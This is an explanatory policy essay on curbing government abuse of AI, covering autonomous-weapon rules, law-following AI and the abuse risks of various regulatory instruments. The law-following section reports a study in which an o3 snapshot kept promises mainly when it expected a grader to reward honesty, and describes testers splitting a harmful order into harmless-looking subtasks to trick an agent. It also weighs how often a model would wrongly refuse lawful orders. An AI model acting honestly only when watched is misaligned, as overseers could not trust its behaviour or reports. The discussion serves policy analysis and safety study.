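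Officials have usually applied the directive to the drone or missile that delivers the force. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the lethal decision is moving into software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them. CSIS would extend the definition to that software. Otherwise, each drone might pass its review while nobody reviewed the software that commands them.

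Outsiders can't easily tell how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) also criticised the directive for allowing waivers and for not covering the CIA, which has used armed drones.

Trump's memorandum ordered an update to the directive by early September 2026, but there seems to be no public report of one. The Senate Armed Services Committee meanwhile put its own rules into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes them:

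- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down.
- The weapon must keep records of how it selected its targets.
- The Pentagon must log failures and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These rules would write into law a policy that the Pentagon can now change on its own. They would still depend on good inspectors, and the committee gave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut by two-thirds. The draft also endorsed lethal autonomous weapons in general, and it didn't forbid the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. The House version gave the Pentagon more freedom. On December 8 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, which replaces the June draft.

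### What Trump and Xi agreed

After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

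No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's account referred more generally to keeping AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an understanding about "major" military decisions, which is narrower than Bessent's "any", and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing.

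Even a written promise that humans would be "involved" might mean little, because an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in one minute, with about an eighth of a second for each, would count as involved. Neither country could easily check whether the other was keeping the promise, because a software change may be enough to turn a drone that needs human approval into one that doesn't. The promise also covers only military decisions, so it doesn't limit how police or domestic intelligence agencies use AI.

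### Amodei's four proposals

Dario Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, includes four ideas for protecting people from their own governments. All of them would need new legislation or new interpretations of existing law.

The first is a set of accountability rules for fully autonomous weapons and the systems that coordinate them. The rules would require these weapons and systems to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of obeying whoever gives the commands. Amodei suggests that judges or a legal review panel could hold an off switch, that developers could train the systems to seek out legitimate oversight, or both. An off switch is useful only if whoever holds it learns of an unlawful order in time and nobody has disconnected it. An enemy would also try to trigger it. Training avoids the delay, but it would be least reliable in a coup, when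 two people might both claim to be the lawful commander.

Amodei would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country. He accepts that democracies may need them against a foreign army but sees no justification for using them on Americans. The law already restricts the military's role in domestic policing, and he would extend the weapons ban to law enforcement. Such a ban is again hard to define. Just Security describes drones made by the defence company Anduril that can find and track targets themselves, although operators reportedly decide whether to strike. A police force could buy such a drone legally, then let it strike without approval in an emergency. The military would also keep the autonomous weapons it had bought for foreign wars, and one more law wouldn't deter someone planning a coup. A ban on police buying the weapons or training with them would be harder to evade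 than a ban on using them.

His third proposal is to close the loophole that lets agencies buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this in 2024, but it died in the Senate. Courts could enforce such a law by excluding evidence that came from bought data, although people can't challenge a search they never hear about. The law would also have to cover conclusions drawn from the data, because an agency might have a company do the analysis and buy only the results. It wouldn't affect the tax, benefit and vehicle records the government already holds. Still, of the four proposals, this one deals most directly with something agencies already do.

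The last is a right to AI advice. Anyone facing a prosecution, a regulatory penalty or similar action would have access to AI at least as capable as whatever the government used in that case. Amodei would base this on the constitutional right to a lawyer, due process, or the law that governs agency procedure. A judge could enforce it by asking both sides which models they used.

A defendant's right to use the same model as the government wouldn't make the two sides equal, because the government could run a thousand copies for a month while the defendant could afford one for a day. But if officials wanted to use a model that nobody outside government could have, the right would require them to lend it to the defendant or use a weaker one. It wouldn't help people whom the government watches but never accuses.

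### Training models to refuse illegal orders

All these laws need people to carry them out, and an automated agency has fewer employees who might object to an illegal order. In a 2025 article in the Fordham Law Review, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose making the AI systems themselves object, which they call law-following AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) likewise proposes that developers design advanced AI agents to reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people giving the orders.

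The model for requiring AI agents to obey the law is the law on human agents. An employee who commits a crime for her employer is still guilty of it, partly so that employers can't profit by having someone else break the law for them. If an AI agent has no such duty, an official can benefit from an illegal act without finding anyone willing to risk prison.

To build a law-following agent, developers could give it illegal orders in training and reward it for refusing them, while also rewarding it for carrying out lawful orders so that it doesn't refuse everything. Current models can read statutes and court decisions, so nobody has to translate the law into code. Testers would then try to trick the agent, for example by splitting an order to make a list of protesters into three jobs, so that one copy of the model collects names, another finds addresses and a third ranks the results. Each job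 looks harmless to the copy doing it, so developers would have to give the model enough context to recognise the full order.

Passing such tests wouldn't prove that a model would obey the law in normal use. Højmark and colleagues found that a late snapshot of o3 kept its promises mainly when it believed a grader rewarded honesty. A model could similarly learn to refuse illegal orders only when it expected someone to be checking.

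#### Who decides what is illegal

A law-following model needs some way to settle disputes about what the law means. There are at least three, each with a different weakness.

| Who decides | What the model does | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Refuses whatever it judges to be illegal | It misreads the law, or adopts its developer's view of it |
| The agency's lawyers | Obeys if they approve the order | They approve what their leaders want |
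| A court or independent panel | Waits for a ruling in doubtful cases | Rulings come too late, or officials never send the case |

The second arrangement would be the most natural for a government, but it has failed with humans. In 2002, US Justice Department lawyers advised that the CIA could legally use interrogation methods, including waterboarding, that many people consider torture. The department later withdrew its main opinion. A model that deferred to those lawyers would have accepted those methods as legal.

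If the model decides which orders to refuse, most of its refusals could be wrong, because illegal orders are probably rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that one order in 10,000 is illegal, and that the model catches 95% of illegal orders but also refuses 1% of lawful ones. Out of a million orders, it would correctly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse almost 10,000. Fewer than one refusal in a hundred would be right, so officials would soon get used to overriding them. If the model wrongly refused only one lawful order in 10,000, about half its refusals would be right, and officials might take them seriously.

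This is an argument for having the model refuse only clear violations and send doubtful cases to an independent lawyer. Armies use a similar standard for soldiers, who must disobey manifestly unlawful orders but usually aren't expected to settle hard legal questions in combat.

#### When the law itself changes

A model that follows the law will also follow bad laws. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament's approval. A model trained to obey the German law of the time would have had to carry out the decrees that followed.

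Developers could train a model to treat certain rights as fixed, even if the legislature changes the law. But then a company or an agency would be choosing which parts of the law count, and the model might obstruct a legitimate constitutional reform. A compromise would be to have the model accept changes to the rules on elections or emergency powers only after courts had reviewed them. That would help only in a country whose courts were still independent.

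Some harmful uses of AI are legal because legislators had only humans in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action may be harmless when a person does it but damaging when AI systems do it at superhuman speed or scale. One example is reading a whole population's records after buying them. Many laws also depend on intent, which doesn't straightforwardly apply to a machine.

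Agencies might not choose law-following models unless required to. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that an old prediction, that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe, has not come true. A statute could allow agencies to use only models that had passed an outside test. Because anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests, inspectors would also have to confirm that the agency was still running the approved version, perhaps by checking the model's hash. If an agency refused to admit inspectors, it could run any model.

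### Limits that companies set

A company can restrict what the government does with its model without waiting for Congress. It can forbid certain uses in the contract, train the model to refuse them, or watch for them and cut off the customer. Contract terms are the weakest of the three, because the company may never find out about a violation. Anthropic, for instance, couldn't directly see whether the Department of War was following Anthropic's terms.

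The administration has since made such limits much harder to keep. Its June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum prevents companies from shutting a system off but does not necessarily prevent a judge from doing so, so it is compatible with Amodei's idea of a legal review panel. It is less clear whether the memorandum allows models that are trained to refuse some orders. It defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective", which suggests that a model could properly refuse an unlawful order. But it also requires "steerable" and "controllable" systems, and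 an official could argue that a model that refuses orders is neither.

The main objection to limits set by AI companies is that nobody elected those companies. CSIS argues that the military should own the software that directs its weapons, because a capability that important can't belong to a private company any more than the nuclear arsenal could. Ownership would protect the armed forces if a chief executive changed their mind. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* took the related view that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

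The objection is strong when a company could switch off a weapon in the middle of a war, but weaker when a company declines, before signing a contract, to sell its product for a particular use. That is because the government can still buy from someone else, build its own model or ask Congress to compel the company. And if Congress never considered whether to allow the use, the official who demands it may have no clearer mandate from voters than the company has.

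Companies' limits on government use of AI are too fragile to rely on. An executive can drop a restriction to win a contract, and the public may never see the contract's terms. Even if most companies keep their restrictions, the government can buy from one that doesn't, or use an open-weight model if one is good enough.

Company limits can still lead legislators to take up an issue. Liang links the Senate's wave of bills on military AI to unease over the administration's changes, including its treatment of Anthropic. The Armed Services Committee mainly followed one of those bills, by Senators Coons and Reed. That bill's protections against domestic surveillance, one of the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow, were less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals.

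## Which forms of oversight are hardest to abuse

The AI Futures Project thinks a ceiling on assessed risk would be the most sensible way to slow AI if officials could run it well, but concedes that a malicious government could abuse one more easily than a limit on computing power. A compute limit applies to every frontier company equally, so a government couldn't easily use it to punish one it disliked. An official might still take a bribe to ignore a breach, but investigators could compare the company's records with the limit. If an assessor exaggerated a company's risk to please the president, however, nobody could prove that the estimate was biased.

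Any rule that responds to danger requires someone to judge the danger, and a government can pressure whoever does the judging.

### Four tests

Four questions help to show how open a rule is to abuse:

1. How much does it leave to an official's judgement?
2. Could officials aim it at one company and leave its competitors alone?
3. What information, or access to models, does the government gain by enforcing it?
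4. Could a court or the public tell if a company broke the rule, or if an official misapplied it?

The third matters even if officials treat every company fairly, because a government that sees every new model early could use what it learns for surveillance or hacking. The table gives rough answers for five instruments.

| Instrument | Official's discretion | Aiming it at one company | What the state gains | Whether outsiders can check |
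|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform compute rule | Low, once the counting rules are fixed | Hard | Records of how companies use their chips | Yes, if auditors publish the totals |
| Licensing by capability | Fairly high | Easy, through delay or extra tests | Early access to each new model | Partly, if officials must give reasons |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | Very high | Easy, through the choice of assessors | Access like an employee's, if assessors share it | Hardly at all |
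| Emergency order | High, but a statute can keep it short | Easy, since it is meant for a single model | Little | Yes, but usually only afterwards |
| Monitoring under a treaty | Low for counting chips, higher for judging research | Possible, through inspections | The location and use of nearly all large clusters | The other government can, but the public mostly can't |

### Punishing one company under each rule

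Suppose an administration wants to punish one of three leading AI companies because it refused a military contract.

To hold back one company under a uniform compute rule, the administration would have to tighten the limit for all three, including two it has no quarrel with. More subtly, it could ignore breaches by the other two. If every company may use 15% of its compute for capability research but the other two secretly use 25%, the company that complies falls behind without any official acting against it. Publishing audited totals for all three would make this hard to hide.

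The administration could also exploit unclear definitions. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that any law on training compute has to settle, such as whether to count the compute that generated artificial training data, or the extra compute when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, a company's run takes 9 × 10²⁵, and a restart adds 1.5 × 10²⁵. The company has exceeded the limit only if officials count the restart. Legislators would need to settle such questions before anyone knew which company the answers would hurt.

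Licensing by capability would make the administration's task much easier, because it could keep asking the company for more tests without ever refusing a licence. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company could lose its lead in a three-month delay, and a judge would have no refusal to review. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from a Washington advocacy group, says the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Legislators could publish the criteria and set a deadline, after which the company could go ahead unless the agency had refused in writing. But an understaffed agency might then run out of time and let a dangerous model through.

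With a ceiling on assessed risk, the government would need to influence only one assessor to stop a company. Suppose the ceiling is 1% a month and three assessors estimate the company's risk at 0.6%, 0.8% and 0.9%. The average is about 0.8%, so the company may continue. If the government replaces the third assessor with one who says 2%, the average rises to 1.1% and the company has to stop. The AI Futures Project's proposal to give each assessor the same weight for every company wouldn't prevent this. Using the middle estimate instead of the average would help, since it would stay at 0.8%, but a government that chose two of the three assessors could still get the result it wanted.

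Emergency orders are the form of oversight that a government can turn against a company most quickly, as the unexplained order against Anthropic in June showed. The most developed attempt to control such orders is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute commentary, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's threshold of deaths or damage for such a risk is much the same as that in California's SB 53. The company would get a fast hearing at which the government would have to prove its case. An order would last 45 days at first and 90 days once final, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it.

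The administration would find this much harder than sending an unexplained letter. But the June controls lasted only 18 days, and a provisional order based on a false finding could last longer and do more harm unless the hearing came early. The bill would also make this power the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. A president could try to get around that by citing another reason, such as export control. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before a House committee, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

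ARI would set a tighter limit. An emergency order would end after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. But the order would stay in force while the court decided, up to a fixed maximum, so a hostile administration would always ask for an extension. ARI's blueprint also suggests that when officials and a company dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, development or release should halt until they resolve the dispute. An administration might therefore be able to halt either one without an emergency, since it could start such a dispute whenever it liked.

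After the June order, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) complained that the country had "no neutral way" to settle whether a model was too dangerous to sell. A quick court hearing would provide a neutral way only if the judge could get technical evidence from someone other than the company or the government.

Monitoring under a treaty would give the state the most information. The AI Futures Project expects that the United States and China would need more access to check each other than a domestic regulator needs, and notes that measuring a data centre's traffic directly could threaten users' privacy. An administration with a grudge against an AI company could falsely accuse it of hiding chips, or delay approval of its next data centre. Foreign inspectors would have their own measurements, which might disprove the accusation, but they would have little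 reason to defend a competitor of their own country's companies.

The danger also depends on what the treaty covers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the deal that Amodei proposed in September would include testing models before release for cybersecurity, biology and alignment risks. Counting chips takes little judgement, but testing for alignment would give officials the kind of discretion they have under a licensing system, and a rival government would also be judging the models.

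None of the five forms of oversight both targets danger well and resists abuse. It looks more promising to combine a uniform compute limit, which would do most of the slowing, with a short emergency power, subject to a prompt hearing, for dangers the limit misses. Officials would then rarely have to judge individual models. The drawback is that companies would have to slow down even when their models were safe, while a company with a dangerous design could continue within the limit until the danger was imminent.

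### Private evaluators with a government licence

Governments could instead leave much of the judging to a "regulatory market", in which the government decides what result it wants and licenses private organisations that compete to check whether companies achieve it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses this alongside registers of frontier models and of autonomous AI agents. Gillian Hadfield argues that governments have thought too much about which rules they want for AI and too little about the institutions that would produce and apply them.

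The FRONTIER Act adopts a version of the idea. The largest developers, roughly five companies, would each have to hire a licensed verifier to assess them continuously. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, adds that competing verifiers could keep improving their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work.

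Private verifiers would put some distance between the president and a decision about a particular company. But officials could put pressure on verifiers by threatening to revoke their licences, so a verifier would have good reason to care what those officials thought of its client. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates the official in charge, an under secretary, in a single line of its definitions. The under secretary would write the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest, their assessments and the loss of their licences. The commerce secretary would appoint this person, who would have no fixed term and need no Senate confirmation.

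The FRONTIER Act would give some enforcement power to officials the president can't dismiss. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and could then sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This would make it harder for a federal administration to overlook a favoured company's breaches.

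Companies could put pressure on verifiers too. With only about five customers in the top tier, a verifier would have a strong reason not to offend any of them. ARI would therefore start with government examiners and bring in private ones only when there was a healthy market. Eventually, each company would have two verifiers for every type of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. If either side had picked a biased verifier, a judge could compare the two reports. The government would still carry out some examinations, and it alone would decide whether a company's safety plan was good enough, so a hostile administration would still control the most important decision.

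### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should cover large AI companies rather than particular models. It could, for example, apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky because of a failure inside the firm, whereas a drug usually stays as safe as it was when it was made.

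Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from the properties of its models. It might fail to protect a powerful new training method from foreign spies, or miss a saboteur among its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties.

A spending test gives officials fewer technical terms to manipulate, since accountants can add up what a company spends. A company also couldn't escape it by training a smaller model, as it might escape a limit on training compute. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 appeared, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it probably fell below the usual compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

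But the test determines only which companies the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what those companies would have to do, and they want regulation to look at a company's activities as a whole. A supervisor who may examine security, hiring and internal governance has many more chances to find fault with a company that the president dislikes, so the duties the law imposes matter more for preventing abuse than the test for coverage. A cap on each company's research compute would fit Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach and still give officials a number to check.

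### Safety reports in the wrong hands

Most proposals for AI regulation worry about companies capturing the regulator. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, also considers the regulator itself as the threat. Macro-prudential regulation looks for dangers that build up across a whole industry, as they did in banking before the crisis of 2008. Pranav Mehta proposes that companies report dangerous capabilities, security failures and signs of misalignment in their internal models to a government coordinator. The coordinator would demand more testing, slower deployment or tighter isolation for models with a higher "effective compute-at-risk":

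effective compute-at-risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely deployed systems. The requirements would tighten for everyone when capabilities surged and loosen when progress slowed, which would discourage racing.

The scheme looks like a compute rule but leaves much more to judgement. Suppose a model has effective training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scores 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach. Multiplying these gives 2 × 10²⁶. An official who raised the scores to 1 and 0.8 would double the result, and the company could face much heavier requirements. Mehta suggests standard tables so that any trained evaluator would assign the same scores. The tables are meant to stop companies from understating their risk, but they would also restrain officials.

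Mehta warns that a coordinator could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, force them to help intelligence agencies, demand back doors into their systems, or retaliate against a company out of favour. Even if well-meaning officials set up a voluntary system, a hostile government could later make it compulsory. The warning applies to Mehta's own design. Mehta suggests that two offices in the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic, serve as the American coordinator.

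The simplest safeguard the paper proposes is to collect less information. Reports would contain evidence about capabilities and security but no model parameters, user data or commercial secrets, so officials would have none of these to misuse. This works well for reports, but less well for testing or embedded evaluators, which need deeper access.

A purpose limit would punish officials who used the reports for anything except safety. They would be hard to catch, because a company may never learn that an intelligence officer has read its report. Mehta therefore proposes that an oversight board, with seats for AI companies and civil society, publish reports on what data the coordinator had looked at.

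Such a board would need a firm legal basis. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks for the US government, existed only under an executive order. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating the hacking of American telecom companies. Congress can make a board harder to abolish by creating it by statute. But the same commentary notes that the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026, so a president could probably replace any members who held government posts. Members appointed by companies and civil society might be harder to remove.

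Legislators can also confine officials' powers to named risks. ARI's list covers weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Regulators could add risks but not remove them. This would stop a lax regulator from dropping a risk that companies found inconvenient, but it wouldn't stop a hostile one from inventing a new risk. An administration could also abuse the existing list by claiming that a chatbot that criticised it was manipulating voters. A list gives better protection if its terms are precise and only Congress can lengthen it.

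Both Mehta and ARI want a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. ARI's plan would last nine years and span at least two presidential elections, so a hostile administration could inherit the powers long before they expired. A shorter term would protect better against abuse, but companies that expected a compute limit to end soon could stockpile chips and run them all at once when the limit expired. Congress could partly avoid this tradeoff by giving the emergency powers a short term and the compute limit a longer one.

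### Karpf's case against letting companies set the pace

Someone who finds all these safeguards too weak might prefer that companies slow themselves down. The September White House accord also relies on companies to police themselves.

Dave Karpf, who writes about the politics and history of the internet, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that self-policing will fail. He thinks Amodei is sincere about the risks and right that commercial competition makes them worse, but observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also argues that Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors fails, because the government requires banks to admit those supervisors and can impose severe fines on banks that ignore them.

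He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth of that for similar work alongside its staff, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were supposed to check. If they earned as much as the staff, he expects the money would come from funders with a large stake in Anthropic. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron while earning large fees from it, until Enron collapsed in 2001.

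In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf proposes making AI companies legally liable when their products hack websites. If the government strictly enforced this liability, he expects the companies would slow themselves down to avoid being "fined out of existence".

His objection to voluntary evaluators is strong, because a company can withdraw their invitation. But he overstates Amodei's faith in self-regulation, because Amodei wants the law to require evaluators and let the government block models.

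Liability does fairly well on the four tests if courts apply it. It covers every company, trials are mostly public, and the government doesn't need to see a model until something has gone wrong. An administration that wanted to punish a company would have to find real harm before suing. But if an agency set the fines, it could ruin a company it disliked and be lenient with the others. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and an AI takeover might leave no courts to sue in.

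Companies can also influence the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation. It found that the proposal described how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it described thresholds, measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. A law with those gaps would free companies from state rules immediately, and a later administration could fill the gaps to suit itself. People who fear regulatory capture and people who fear state abuse therefore both have a reason to want precise rules.

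### Slow safeguards and rules that go out of date

Hearings, boards and second opinions all take time. Mehta acknowledges that banking supervisors deal with credit cycles that last years, while AI capabilities can change within weeks or months. If officials need a court's permission to act, a dangerous model might cause harm before they get it. If they can act first, a company they have wrongly punished falls behind its competitors until a judge rules. Anthropic waited six months for its final judgment in San Francisco, and at the current rate of progress, a company that had to stop work for that long might never catch up.

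Precise rules resist abuse because officials can't change them at will, but for the same reason they go out of date. As training methods improve, dangerous models can fall below a fixed compute threshold. A spending test could also miss a small company with unusually efficient methods, although Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need updating less often than a test based on models.

ARI proposes that the regulator review its compute threshold on a fixed schedule. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* proposes changing the FRONTIER Act so that officials could lower its threshold rather than raise it. Any power to adjust a limit brings back some discretion. Congress could reduce this discretion by writing a formula into the law that lowered the limit each year based on a published estimate of algorithmic progress. Estimates of that rate vary so widely that officials could easily argue for a convenient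 figure, but whichever figure they chose would apply to every company.
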